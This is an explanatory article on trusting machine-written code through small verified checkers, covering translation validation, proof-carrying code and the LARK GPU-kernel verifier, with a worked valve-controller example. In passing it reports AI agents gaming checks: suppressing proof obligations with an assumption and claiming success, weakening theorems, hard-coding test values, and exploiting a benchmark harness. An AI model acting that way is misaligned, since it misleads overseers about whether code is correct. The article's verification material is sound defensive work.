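# Qualifying the checker instead of the generator for machine-written code

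## The strategy and the terms it needs

When an AI model writes a program, somebody has to decide whether to use it. They can build up confidence in the model, or they can leave the model untrusted and have a second, much smaller program, the checker, accept or reject each program the model writes. To establish that the checker can be trusted, engineers prove it correct, test it and, where a safety standard applies, *qualify* it, which means supplying the evidence that the standard requires before a tool's result may replace a mandatory activity. The arrangement is older than AI code generators. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of a verified compiler, traces programs that mechanically check proofs back to Automath in 1967. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) states the principle as "agents propose, solvers verify" and describes a system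 in which AI agents examine systems code with an existing verification tool.

A large model is hard to assess. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads source code. It accepts arbitrary text, so no test campaign comes close to covering the requests it will receive. The vendor may also replace it next month, and the earlier test results would then be for a model no longer in use. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* raises this unpredictability of commercial models as a concern and warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, cites an industrial report of a coding agent that used an assumption to suppress failing proof obligations and then reported success.

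A single program from such a model is much easier to check than the model itself, because it is a fixed piece of text whose correctness doesn't depend on which model or version wrote it. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) make the same point about ordinary software in *Certifying Algorithms*, a survey of algorithms that justify their own answers. They note that it is often easy to show that one output of a program is correct, but difficult to show that the whole program is.

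### A valve controller

Take a small piece of control software. In each cycle it receives the previous position of a valve and a requested position, both whole numbers from 0 to 100, and it returns the new position. The new position must stay within 0 to 100 and may differ from the previous one by at most 5. The reference code, which a person wrote, is this:

```
lo  = max(0, prev - 5)
hi  = min(100, prev + 5)
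out = min(max(request, lo), hi)
```

The first two lines compute the lowest and highest positions the valve may take next, and the third limits the request to that range. With the valve at 40 and a request for 90, `lo` is 35 and `hi` is 45, so the output is 45. If the request stays at 90, the valve reaches 90 after ten cycles.

An AI model, asked for the same function, returns a version with a different first line. It computes `lo` as `prev - 5`, without the floor at 0, in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic, where a variable holds a whole number from 0 to 255. For a previous position of 40 and a request of 90, this version also gives 45. Someone now has to decide whether to load it into the controller.

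### Generator, checker and specification

The *generator* is the program that proposes code or a proof and that nobody trusts; here it is the model that wrote the variant. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects each proposal, and people do have to trust it. What they need the system to do is the *requirement*, which usually exists only as ordinary language, like the sentence above about 0 to 100 and steps of 5. A checker can do nothing with that sentence. It needs a *specification*, a formal statement against which it judges the output, for instance

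$$\forall\, prev, request \in \{0,\dots,100\}:\quad 0 \le out \le 100 \;\text{ and }\; |out - prev| \le 5.$$

*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) defines a specification as a condition $Spec(B)$ on observable behaviours $B$. A program $C$ satisfies the specification, written $C \models Spec$, if every behaviour that $C$ can show meets the condition. Very different programs may satisfy the same specification. In Leroy's example, a program that prints 7 and a program that prints 11 both satisfy "print a prime number".

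A generator can supply its output with a *certificate*, extra data such as a proof that makes correctness easier to check. McConnell and colleagues ask that the checking program be simple and that users can easily understand why a valid certificate establishes the claim. Without that understanding, the difficulty has only moved from the program to the theory behind the certificate.

A checker can go wrong in two directions. A *false acceptance* lets through an output that violates the specification, and a *false rejection* turns away an output that meets it. A checker that never commits the first error is *sound*, and one that never commits the second is *complete*:

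$$\text{sound:}\quad \mathit{Check}(C) = \text{accept} \;\Longrightarrow\; C \models Spec$$

$$\text{complete:}\quad C \models Spec \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathit{Check}(C) = \text{accept}$$

Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Leroy notes that a compiler that always reports an error likewise satisfies his definition of a verified compiler but is useless. The strategy requires absolute soundness but only enough completeness to be workable. Philipp, whose AI agents write both checkers and the proofs that the checkers are sound, drops completeness from his goals because rejecting a good certificate reduces coverage but never affects soundness.

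The last term is the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for an acceptance to be reliable. It includes the checker, the specification, the semantics of the programming language (the precise account of what each construct does), the compiler and the hardware. It tends to be larger than people expect. Philipp set out to trust no component by default, but his trusted base still includes a proof assistant's core, a code generator, two compilers, part of a program verifier, several parsers, the few lines that print the verdict, and the human review of the specifications.

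### Finding and checking

A small program can judge the work of a huge one because checking an answer often takes far less effort than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, while checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. With numbers of six hundred digits, the multiplication is still instant, but nobody has published a method for finding the factors on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. Solving a Sudoku may involve many dead ends, but checking a filled grid only requires looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and confirming that the printed clues are still there.

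Mathematical proof is lopsided in the same way. Finding a proof may take years, while checking a fully formal one means confirming that each step follows from earlier steps by a permitted rule. According to *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture on the Lean proof assistant, Lean's reference checker has about 8,000 lines of code, and the search that produces the proofs can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable. Specialists call the requirement for such a small, independent checker the de Bruijn criterion.

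In all of these cases, the answer exhibits something. It is often harder to check a claim that something doesn't exist. A filled Sudoku grid proves that a solution exists, but doesn't show that it is the only one. McConnell and colleagues give the standard case from logic, a formula built from true-or-false variables. If some assignment of values makes the formula true, that assignment is a short certificate. If none does, a step-by-step refutation can serve as the certificate. Each step is easy to check, but the number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

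Some tasks resist certificates completely. McConnell and colleagues prove this for the task of taking a program and an input, on the promise that the program eventually halts on that input, and returning its result. Doing the task is easy: run the program. A certifying version would also have to stop when the promise is false, and then prove either that its answer is right or that the promise was broken. To manage that for every input it would essentially have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. (If the certifying version may run forever on inputs that break the promise, the obstacle disappears.)

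Judging code is closer to these harder cases than to multiplying 83 by 97. The code is a single output of the generator, but its specification covers every input it may run on, including those nobody has seen yet. Leroy notes that whether a compiled program preserves the meaning of its source is undecidable in general, so no procedure can settle every case. A sound checker that always finishes must therefore reject any program for which it can't establish the property, including some correct ones. Such a checker also can't judge properties that nobody has stated formally, such as whether the next engineer will find the code readable.

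### Tests, reviewers and monitors

A test suite runs a program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. Passing is evidence about those inputs. That the program also works on all other inputs is a guess, often a good one when the code wasn't written specifically to pass the tests. Generated code may well be. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay from the developers of Lean, describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents built in two weeks, and says that the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. The essay adds that a proof, unlike a test suite, cannot be gamed. That seems too strong, since the agent that suppressed its proof obligations with an assumption had gamed a verifier. The claim is safe only when the generator cannot alter the theorem, the permitted assumptions or the checker.

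Unusually, tests can cover every valid input to the valve. There are 101 × 101 = 10,201 valid pairs of inputs, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. Comparing every result with the specification would amount to a proof by cases. This approach becomes impractical for much larger inputs. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second.

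A human reviewer, unlike a formal checker, can compare the code with the requirement and notice that the specification itself makes no sense. But a reviewer follows no fixed rule, gets tired, and gives no guarantee. The Heartbleed flaw in the OpenSSL library survived two years of code review, according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* Some teams have given up on review. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes StrongDM, a maker of security software, where agents write, test and ship production code while people design the specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores. Philipp also has no human read the generated code or proofs, but replaces the reviewer with a checker that has a soundness proof rather than with test scores.

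A run-time monitor may use a formal specification too. Sankar (1989) studied how to check automatically, while a program runs, whether it behaves consistently with its specification. On the valve, a monitor would compare each new position with the limits and would need a safe response to any position outside them, such as holding the valve still. A monitor checks the current execution and finds a fault when it occurs, whereas a formal checker works before release and covers all inputs in the specification. Despite its name, the "program checker" of Blum and Kannan is closer to a monitor because, as Mori and Itoh explain, it determines with high probability whether a program's answer on one given input is correct.

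### What an acceptance claims

If the checker is sound and the rest of the trusted base is right, an accepted output meets the specification it was checked against. Acceptance gives no information about the generator or its next output, and a rejection supports even less. In Philipp's system, a "certified" verdict means that the property holds for the input as the trusted parser read it, relative to the reviewed specification. This assumes only the items on the published list of trusted parts. Nothing follows from a "not certified" verdict.

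Anyone who relies on an acceptance in practice is relying on these premises:

1. The checker that actually runs is sound. A correct algorithm on paper doesn't settle this. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers. In an experiment on his own, a copy with its exit calls swapped still passed formal verification, although it printed "verified" on every rejection.

2. The specification is the one that people reviewed. A generator that can edit it can make almost anything pass. In *Agentic Model Checking* the agents themselves infer the specifications, so the solver's verdict there is relative to a statement that came from the untrusted side.

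3. The specification expresses the requirement. The conditional statement above holds without this premise, but an acceptance is of little practical use without it. Freer and Subramanian call the danger specification risk and point out that no proof checker can remove it, because a proof checker only compares a proof with a stated theorem. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports non-trivial specification bugs in code that had already gone through verification.

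4. The checker's model of the programming language matches the real language. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, has had bugs that could make it produce wrong code without warning. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through the places where such errors can enter, and the modelling of the source and target languages is among them.

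5. The machine runs what the checker accepted. The accepted text must be the text that goes into the build, and the compiler and the processor must carry it out faithfully.

6. The inputs satisfy the conditions that the specification takes for granted. The valve specification assumes that `prev` is the valve's true position. If a faulty sensor reports 40 while the valve stands at 60, a request for 90 makes even the reference code return 45, and the valve moves by 15 in one cycle.

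## Comparing the output with its source

When a trusted version of a program already exists, it can serve as the specification for a new one. A compiler works from source code, and an AI model that speeds up a function or ports it to another chip often works from a version already in use. The checker can then accept the new program only after establishing that it behaves like the old one on every permitted input. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) introduced this method for compilers and code generators. The method checks the output of each run instead of proving in advance that the translator always works.

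A program that passes the comparison has the same errors as its source. If the reference code for the valve allowed steps of 6, a validator would accept a replacement that also allowed them and reject one that limited steps to 5.

### The valve variant, step by step

Translation validation takes five steps, and the valve code is short enough to do them by hand.

1. Give both programs a common semantics, so that both become formulas over the same kind of values. Write $p$ for `prev`, $r$ for `request` and $h = \min(100, p+5)$ for `hi`. In the reference, `lo` is $\max(0, p-5)$. In the variant it is $(p-5) \bmod 256$, because unsigned 8-bit arithmetic wraps around below 0.

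2. Match program points. This code has no loops, so the start and the end of the two functions are enough.

3. State a relation between the variables at the matched points. At the start, both functions hold the same $p$ and $r$, each from 0 to 100. At the end, they must hold the same `out`.

4. Generate the proof obligations. Here there is one:

$$\forall p, r \in \{0,\dots,100\}:\quad \min(\max(r,\,(p-5) \bmod 256),\,h) \;=\; \min(\max(r,\,\max(0,\,p-5)),\,h)$$

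5. Discharge each obligation or return a counterexample. A validator can give the negated formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the obligation holds. If it finds some, they are an input on which the programs differ.

For previous positions of 5 or more, the two lower limits are equal and so are the outputs. Below 5, $p-5$ wraps around to a number between 251 and 255. That is larger than any request, so the variant always returns $p+5$, while the reference returns the smaller of $r$ and $p+5$. The outputs therefore differ whenever $r < p+5$. At previous positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, this happens for 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 requests respectively, or 35 of the 10,201 pairs. With the valve at 3 and a request for 0, the reference gives 0 and the variant gives 8. In service, the valve would never stay shut.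 With a constant request for 0, it would step down to 0, open to 5, return to 0 and repeat the cycle.

Random testing would probably not have found this fault. A hundred uniformly random input pairs would all miss it with probability $(1 - 35/10201)^{100}$, or about 71%, and even a thousand would all miss it about 3% of the time.

The variant also meets the earlier specification of range and step size on every pair, so a sound and complete checker given only that specification would accept it. The comparison exposes the fault because the reference also determines which way the valve should move.

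A correct verdict depends on using the right semantics and the right relation. Over ordinary integers, dropping the floor at 0 doesn't change the output, because `lo` becomes negative and no request is below 0. A validator that treated the 8-bit variable as an unbounded integer would therefore accept the faulty variant. The same shortcut is correct in signed arithmetic, but a validator whose relation also required equal values of `lo` after the first line would reject it, since `lo` would be −2 in one program and 0 in the other.

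### Matching loops

A loop may run any number of times, so a validator can't write it out as one finite formula. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, works through a loop that fills an array `a` with the values `g*i + 3`. In simplified form, the source is this:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    a[i] = g*i + 3
    i = i + 1
return i
```

The compiler replaces the multiplication with a running sum and tests the loop condition at the bottom:

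```
r0 = 0
if n > 0:
    c  = g
    r2 = 3
    do:
        a[r0] = r2
        r0 = r0 + 1
        r2 = r2 + c
    while r0 < n
return r0
```

The validator matches the beginnings of the two loop bodies and relates the variables there by three equations: $i = r0$, $g = c$ and $g \cdot i + 3 = r2$. Necula calls a list of matched points and their equations a *simulation relation*. Checking it is a proof by induction. The equations hold on first entry, because $g \cdot 0 + 3 = 3$. If they hold at the start of one pass, they must hold at the start of the next, which for the third equation means

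$$g \cdot (i+1) + 3 \;=\; r2 + c.$$

Multiplying out the left side gives $g \cdot i + 3 + g$, which equals $r2 + c$ by the assumptions. The validator must also show that both loops stop at the same time and leave memory in the same state. A few obligations then cover every value of $n$.

Finding the relation is usually harder than checking it, and no method finds it in every case. Necula notes that the compiler would ideally supply the relation along with the code, which leads to the certificates described in the next section. His own validator instead infers it from the code before and after each compiler pass.

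### Refinement instead of equality

The loop proof assumes that writing to `a[i]` never changes `g`, but nothing in the program checks `i` against the length of the array. A write past the end could overwrite `g`, and the two versions would then compute different values. Necula lets his validator make the same assumption as GCC, the GNU C compiler. C leaves the result of such a write undefined, so a compiler may produce code that does anything in that case.

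Equality is therefore too strict a test, and validators check *refinement* instead. Let $\mathit{Beh}(P,x)$ be the set of behaviours that the language definition permits for program $P$ on input $x$. If $P$ does something undefined on $x$, the set contains every possible behaviour. The target $T$ refines the source $S$ if

$$\forall x:\quad \mathit{Beh}(T,x) \subseteq \mathit{Beh}(S,x).$$

The target may show any behaviour that the source permits. If the source permits only one, as in the valve code, the target must show that one.

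A compiler may replace the C expression `x + 1 > x`, for a signed 32-bit `x`, with the constant `true`. At the largest value, 2,147,483,647, the addition overflows, which C leaves undefined. On ordinary hardware the sum wraps to a negative number and the comparison is false, so a test for equal machine results would reject a legal optimisation. A refinement check accepts the optimisation but rejects the reverse replacement, because that would introduce undefined behaviour into a program that had none.

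An advantage of refinement is that if every behaviour of the source meets a specification, so does every behaviour of a target that refines it. But acceptance gives no information about the target's behaviour on inputs for which the source is undefined. For example, when an AI model ports old C code, the validated result can do something entirely new wherever the old code overflowed.

*GCC Translation Validation* (2022) describes a small validator built on this definition. It takes two functions in GCC's intermediate code and checks whether they return the same value on every input that doesn't trigger undefined behaviour. Despite many limitations, it found a few bugs in GCC when its developer ran it on several of the compiler's test suites.

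The model for that tool was Alive2 (2021), by Lopes and colleagues, which validates transformations in the LLVM compiler framework. Its predecessor Alive, according to Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018), handled only small local optimisations and no loops. Alive2 handles loops by unrolling them up to a fixed number of iterations. With a bound of eight, it misses a fault that first appears in the ninth iteration. This hardly matters to developers hunting for compiler bugs, but it does matter to a team that wants to release code because the validator accepted it. A bounded validator isn't sound for that purpose unless the loops provably stay within the bound.

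### From one example to whole compilers

Pnueli and colleagues validated a translator that turns SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. Their example program reads a number and counts down to 1 before reading the next, with outputs such as 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. One step of the SIGNAL program corresponds to a full pass through the C loop, during which the variables change one at a time. The programs can therefore agree only at one point in the loop, and the relation treats every signal as absent everywhere else. An analyser finds the relation and writes a proof script, and a separate proof checker gives the final approval. Pnueli and colleagues kept that checker simple enough that a person could almost verify it by reading it.

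They also explain that the analyser can work automatically because their code generator always produces a loop of the same shape. The loop determines which signals are present, reads the inputs, computes the outputs, writes them and updates the stored values. For two arbitrary programs, an analyser cannot always construct the relation. The paper demonstrates the method on that one small program. In *Modular Translation Validation of a Full-sized Synchronous Compiler using Off-the-shelf Verification Tools*, Ngo, Talpin and colleagues later adapted it to a 20-year-old code-generation suite with 500,000 lines of C.

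Necula applied the idea to an unmodified optimising compiler, GCC, which can write out its intermediate code after each of up to 13 passes. His validator compares each version with the one before. Two executions count as equivalent if they make the same function calls and returns, with the same memory contents each time. The validator has 10,500 lines of code, about as many as a typical GCC pass. He ran it while compiling GCC itself (5,909 functions and about four million intermediate instructions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions and about one million instructions). Validating a pass took roughly four times as long as the pass itself, not counting the time to write and read the intermediate files.

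Two known bugs in an older GCC, one in register allocation and one in loop unrolling, produced equations that the validator couldn't resolve. In the unrolling case, the validator also raised three false alarms on a program of only 100 lines. Necula therefore presents the tool as an aid to compiler testing and says the false alarms must be brought under control before it can be used in practice. His validator also skips the parser and the final code generator, so even a run with no alarms doesn't show that the machine code matches the C source.

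### Validators with their own proof

This only helps if the validator itself is correct, so Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal verification of translation validators*, proved two validators correct in the Coq proof assistant. The validators check two forms of instruction scheduling, an optimisation that reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. Each validator needs a soundness theorem: if it accepts a target, the target refines the source. The scheduler then needs no proof and can use any heuristic, because the validator rejects the result if the scheduler makes a mistake. A verified compiler like CompCert can therefore use such an optimisation.

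In *Verified validation of Lazy Code Motion*, Tristan and Leroy (2009) verified a validator for an optimisation that moves computations across loops. Suppose a program enters a loop that may run forever and then performs a division that may fail. If the compiler moves the division before the loop, a program that would have run forever could crash instead. The validator includes a check that rejects such moves.

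A check like that suits one kind of optimisation, but a proved validator can still leave the generator much freedom. Fasse (2021), in *Code Transformations to Increase Prepass Scheduling Opportunities in CompCert*, added a pass that renames registers before scheduling, without changing the existing validation approach.

The C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, already had a machine-checked correctness proof, but anyone relying on it also had to trust the compiler. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) removed that need by proving that the compiled binary refines the 9,500 lines of C source, which exttended the correctness result to the binary. They covered every function in the earlier proof, but both proofs omit the assembly routines and the memory accesses that control hardware. They used an unmodified GCC 4.5.1 at its first optimisation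 level, and could handle most of the kernel at the second. The research group Trustworthy Systems reports a later toolchain for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

The compiler no longer has to be trusted, but the tools that compare its output with the source do. These include highly optimised SMT solvers, and *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) raises the question of whether their answers are right. The paper reports work towards repeating the result with the most dependable tools available.

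### Proving once or validating every run

A proof of the compiler covers all future outputs. It adds nothing to compilation time, and no build fails because a validator couldn't verify an optimisation. However, the proof applies to only one version. Pnueli and colleagues warn that even minor revisions require redoing it, which tends to discourage design changes. Ngo makes the same objection in *Formal Verification of Synchronous Data-flow Program Transformations Toward Certified Compilers*. The proof may also have gaps. In *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) lists several C features, including bit-fields, that CompCert at the time expanded in an unproved step after parsing.

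Validation takes time on every run and sometimes rejects correct code, but it works with a compiler that somebody else wrote and keeps changing. Tristan and Leroy combine the two methods by proving a small program correct once and then running it on every output. Nobody knows how to write a one-time proof for an AI model, so validating each output is the only one of these options left.

### Code rewritten by an AI model

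A compiler pass changes a program in a limited way that the validator's developers can look up. Necula ran his validator on small examples to find out which algebraic rules it needed, and says that most of the effort in maintaining such a tool goes into keeping its simplification rules as powerful as the compiler's. An AI model may change the algorithm, the data layout and the division of work between threads all at once. It returns only the final text, so there are no intermediate versions to compare, and the next rewrite may rely on an identity that no earlier one used. A validator for such code therefore can't assume a fixed set of transformations. The seL4 work already relied less on such a set. Sewell reports in his 2017 thesis that his method handles many complex compiler transformations without addressing each one specifically.

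*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem for GPU kernels, routines that run on many threads of a graphics processor at once. AI agents increasingly write these routines, and tests have been an unreliable check on them. The paper cites a finding that kernels showed false speedups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting the test harness of a popular benchmark. When the affected tasks were excluded, the average reported speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

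LARK compares a kernel with a reference written in PyTorch, a Python library in which a matrix multiplication takes one line. Zhang and colleagues argue that translation validation doesn't apply directly, because the model didn't derive the kernel from a source. But LARK still includes all five steps of the valve example. It differs mainly in how it finds the relation, which AI agents propose and the proof assistant Lean checks.

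The common semantics consists of a Lean model of the GPU and definitions of its instructions, which the team fixes before any kernel arrives. They tested each definition against real hardware on random operands. One test exposed an instruction that they had defined as $e^x$ when it computes $2^x$. A conventional program then translates the kernel into this model, and the proof proceeds in three stages:

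- Lean checks that no two threads can touch the same memory cell at the same time if at least one of them writes to it. Such a *data race* makes the result depend on timing. In one example, a 300-line matrix multiplication lacks a single barrier instruction, so one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. The faulty kernel can pass every test if the hardware happens to run the threads in a favourable order.
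- An agent divides the kernel into segments and loops that a proof can handle, and proves that this restructured version equals the original.
- An agent proves, segment by segment, that the restructured version computes what the PyTorch reference computes.

Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by an agent results in a failed proof and never in a false theorem. Slightly simplified, the theorem in the final certificate is

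$$\forall x, \sigma:\quad \mathit{In}(\sigma, x) \;\Longrightarrow\; K \text{ is race-free} \;\wedge\; \exists \sigma'.\; \mathit{run}_K(\sigma) = \sigma' \;\wedge\; \mathit{Out}(\sigma') = S(x).$$

Here $x$ is the input data, $\sigma$ a machine state that holds $x$ in the agreed place, $K$ the kernel and $S$ the reference. For every such $\sigma$, $K$ finishes without a fault and leaves the right answer in the agreed output region.

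This theorem covers exact real numbers, but a GPU rounds. For example, softmax divides the exponential of each input by the sum of all the exponentials, and careful code first subtracts the largest input from every input so that the exponentials don't overflow. The subtraction doesn't change the result over the real numbers, so the theorem can't distinguish a kernel that includes it from one that omits it and fails on large inputs. LARK leaves rounding to ordinary tests. The theorem also doesn't cover integer overflow, which was the fault in the valve variant, although LARK lists integer wraparound among the constructs its translator refuses. The model's memory is also unlimited, so a certified kernel could still write outside the memory allocated to it.

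Users also have to trust Lean, the GPU model, the instruction definitions and the conventions for where data is stored. They rely on a classical result that race-free threads may be treated as if they ran one after another, which Zhang and colleagues take from the literature without proving it in Lean. AI agents helped write the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, and only tests check that it matches the original. To its credit, the team attaches the list of assumptions to every certificate.

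In the main experiment, several AI models tried to verify the same set of generated kernels. GLM 5.3, the best of four smaller models, verified ten of the twelve single-operation kernels in PTX, Nvidia's low-level GPU language, and nine in CUDA. Two of the other models verified only three in each language. Opus 5.5, a stronger model, verified all five kernels that combine several operations, while GLM 5.3 verified one. The PTX kernels were faster than the fastest vendor library on 11 of the 14 tasks for which one exists. A certificate from GLM 5.3 cost about $73 on average. The later analysis found no fault in the two PTX kernels that GLM 5.3 failed to verify, but no model could finish their proofs.

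To check for false acceptances, the team made 42 faulty copies of verified kernels, each with one change, and LARK rejected them all. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the copies covered only three kernels and five kinds of change. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier tools for AI-written kernels cover less. Volta compares a kernel with another low-level kernel, using an unverified decision procedure, and its evaluation covered only the first pair of thread blocks. ProofWright proves equivalence only for kernels that compute each output element separately.

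Zhang and colleagues also tried ten kernels from widely used open-source libraries. LARK accepted nine and rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel from the llm.c project, because it has a real data race, though a harmless one because the program discards the value it reads. But the team had adapted all ten kernels to fit the tool, and the changes preserved the meaning of only one of the nine accepted. For example, they removed the step that unpacks the weights from a kernel that multiplies by compressed 4-bit weights. The certificate applies to the adapted version, so a team that deploys the library's original runs code that Lean never checked.

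## Checking a certificate supplied with the code

A validator that compares two programs has to find an argument that they agree. The recipient can instead require the generator to send an argument with the code, as a certificate that the checker only has to confirm. This also works when no trusted earlier version exists, because the certificate can concern any property that the recipient can state formally.

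Necula and Lee (1996) introduced this arrangement for machine code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* and called it *proof-carrying code*. They wanted an operating-system kernel to run an untrusted user's machine code inside its own memory, at full speed, without checking each memory access at run time.

### Proof-carrying code, step by step

In their example, a kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A process may install code that works on its own entry. The code may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag isn't 0. The kernel starts the code with the address of the entry in register `r0`. Rewritten from assembly language, one such program is this:

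```
r1 = r0 + 8           # address of the data
r0 = mem[r0 + 8]      # the data
r2 = mem[r1 - 8]      # the tag
r0 = r0 + 1
if r2 == 0: return
mem[r1] = r0          # write the data back
return
```

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It contains a set of proof rules, a precondition that the kernel guarantees when it starts the code, and a *verification-condition generator*, a program that turns code into a formula. Write $rd(a)$ and $wr(a)$ for permission to read and write address $a$, and $m(a)$ for its contents. Slightly simplified, the precondition is

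$$Pre:\quad rd(r_0) \;\wedge\; rd(r_0+8) \;\wedge\; (m(r_0) \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_0+8)).$$

2. The producer computes the formula. The verification-condition generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards, collecting what must hold for the rest of the program to be safe. The final return needs nothing. The write needs $wr(r_1)$, and the branch before it weakens this to $r_2 \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_1)$. Each of the two reads adds a permission, and the assignments replace registers by the expressions they hold. At the top of the program, the result is

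$$\forall r_0, m:\; Pre \Rightarrow rd(r_0+8) \wedge rd(r_0+8-8) \wedge (m(r_0+8-8) \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_0+8)).$$

3. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code. Here the proof mainly needs $r_0+8-8 = r_0$, after which every part follows from the precondition. In 64-bit machine arithmetic this equation holds only if $r_0$ is a valid register value, so the full precondition includes that as well.

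4. The recipient runs its own copy of the verification-condition generator on the code it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula.

5. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the code without any further checks.

If the producer deletes the branch, the formula requires $wr(r_0+8)$ whatever the tag is. That doesn't follow from the precondition, so sound rules allow no proof. An attacker who changes the code in transit usually changes the formula too, and the old proof doesn't prove the new formula. The altered code can pass the check only if it still obeys the policy. A digital signature doesn't protect against a bad producer in this way because, as Necula and Lee point out, one can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

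The formula doesn't depend on what the program adds to the data. If the fourth line added 2 instead of 1, the formula would be the same and the old proof would still pass. So the recipient knows that the code is safe to run, but not that it does what it is supposed to do.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small routines that a kernel runs on every incoming network packet to decide whether to pass it to an application. The policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and branch only forwards. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor and measured them on a 175 MHz machine.

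| The filter accepts | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The sizes include a symbol table, and the proof is about three times as large as the code. The proof checker is about five pages of C. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, although Necula and Lee call their theorem prover a toy.

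The usual alternative at the time was to interpret each filter and test its memory accesses as it ran, which was about ten times slower than running a proof-carrying filter. Another method inserts run-time checks into the machine code, and the proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters with those checks. The TCP filter's proof had to be checked only once, and the filter saved enough time to make up for this after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. The network in the experiment carried about 1,000 packets per second, so 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

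These programs are easy cases because they contain no loops. With a loop, the producer must also supply an *invariant*, a statement that holds at the start of every pass. Necula and Lee wrote the invariants by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, whose proof took 3.6 ms to check. They regard finding invariants as the main obstacle to automatic proofs. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program, though theirs didn't. A producer who can't find a proof can add a run-time check that makes the proof easier. For example, an AI model could add a test for an array index that it can't prove to be in range.

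### Certifying and certified compilers

Few programmers want to write safety proofs. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a compiler that produces them. Touchstone translates a type-safe subset of C into optimised Alpha code. It also emits the types of each function's arguments and results, and an invariant for every loop. A verification-condition generator computes a safety formula from the code and these annotations, a theorem prover proves the formula, and a small checker confirms the proof. Safety depends on the verification-condition generator and the checker being correct, but not on the compiler or the prover.

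The annotations matter because optimisation removes checks that show the code is safe. In a program that adds up an array, the compiler deletes the bounds check on the index because the loop condition already ensures that the index is within bounds. Someone reading only the machine code sees an unguarded memory access. The invariant records that the index is never negative, and the loop condition provides the upper limit.

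On eight benchmark programs, the proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the machine code. Compilation took 72% of the total time, proving took 22%, and computing the formulas and checking the proofs together took 6%. The language lacked floating-point numbers, function pointers and recursive data structures, so these figures come from fairly simple code.

A *certifying* compiler like Touchstone supplies evidence for each output, so the compiler itself may contain any number of bugs. A *certified* compiler, such as CompCert, has been proved correct, so its outputs need no evidence. The two kinds of proof usually differ in content. CompCert is proved to produce programs that behave as the source permits, whereas a Touchstone certificate covers only type and memory safety. If Touchstone compiled an integer addition as a subtraction, the certificate could still be valid. Necula and Lee report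 that the certifier caught a large number of bugs during development and missed only one, which left the output type-safe. That ratio may not hold for an AI model, because many compiler bugs corrupt registers or addresses, while a model can write safe code for the wrong task. The faulty valve variant accesses no memory, so a memory-safety certificate for it would be trivial.

### Removing the formula generator from the trusted base

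The proof checker in these systems is small, but the verification-condition generator is large. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) cites a commercial implementation whose generator had 23,000 lines of C. A bug in the generator makes the code producer prove the wrong formula and the recipient check it. The recipient also has to trust typing rules that had been proved sound only on paper, if at all.

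Appel's version does without both. It defines the processor's instructions directly in logic, as a relation $s \to s'$ that holds if one permitted instruction takes the machine from state $s$ to state $s'$. An instruction that would violate the policy, for instance by reading a forbidden address, has no next state. A starting state $s$ is then safe if the machine can never get stuck:

$$\forall s'.\quad s \to^{*} s' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists s''.\; s' \to s''.$$

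Here $\to^{*}$ stands for any number of steps. The producer must prove this statement, and every typing rule used in the proof, from the axioms of logic and arithmetic. A producer with a new type system can justify it inside the proof, so the recipient doesn't have to change the checker.

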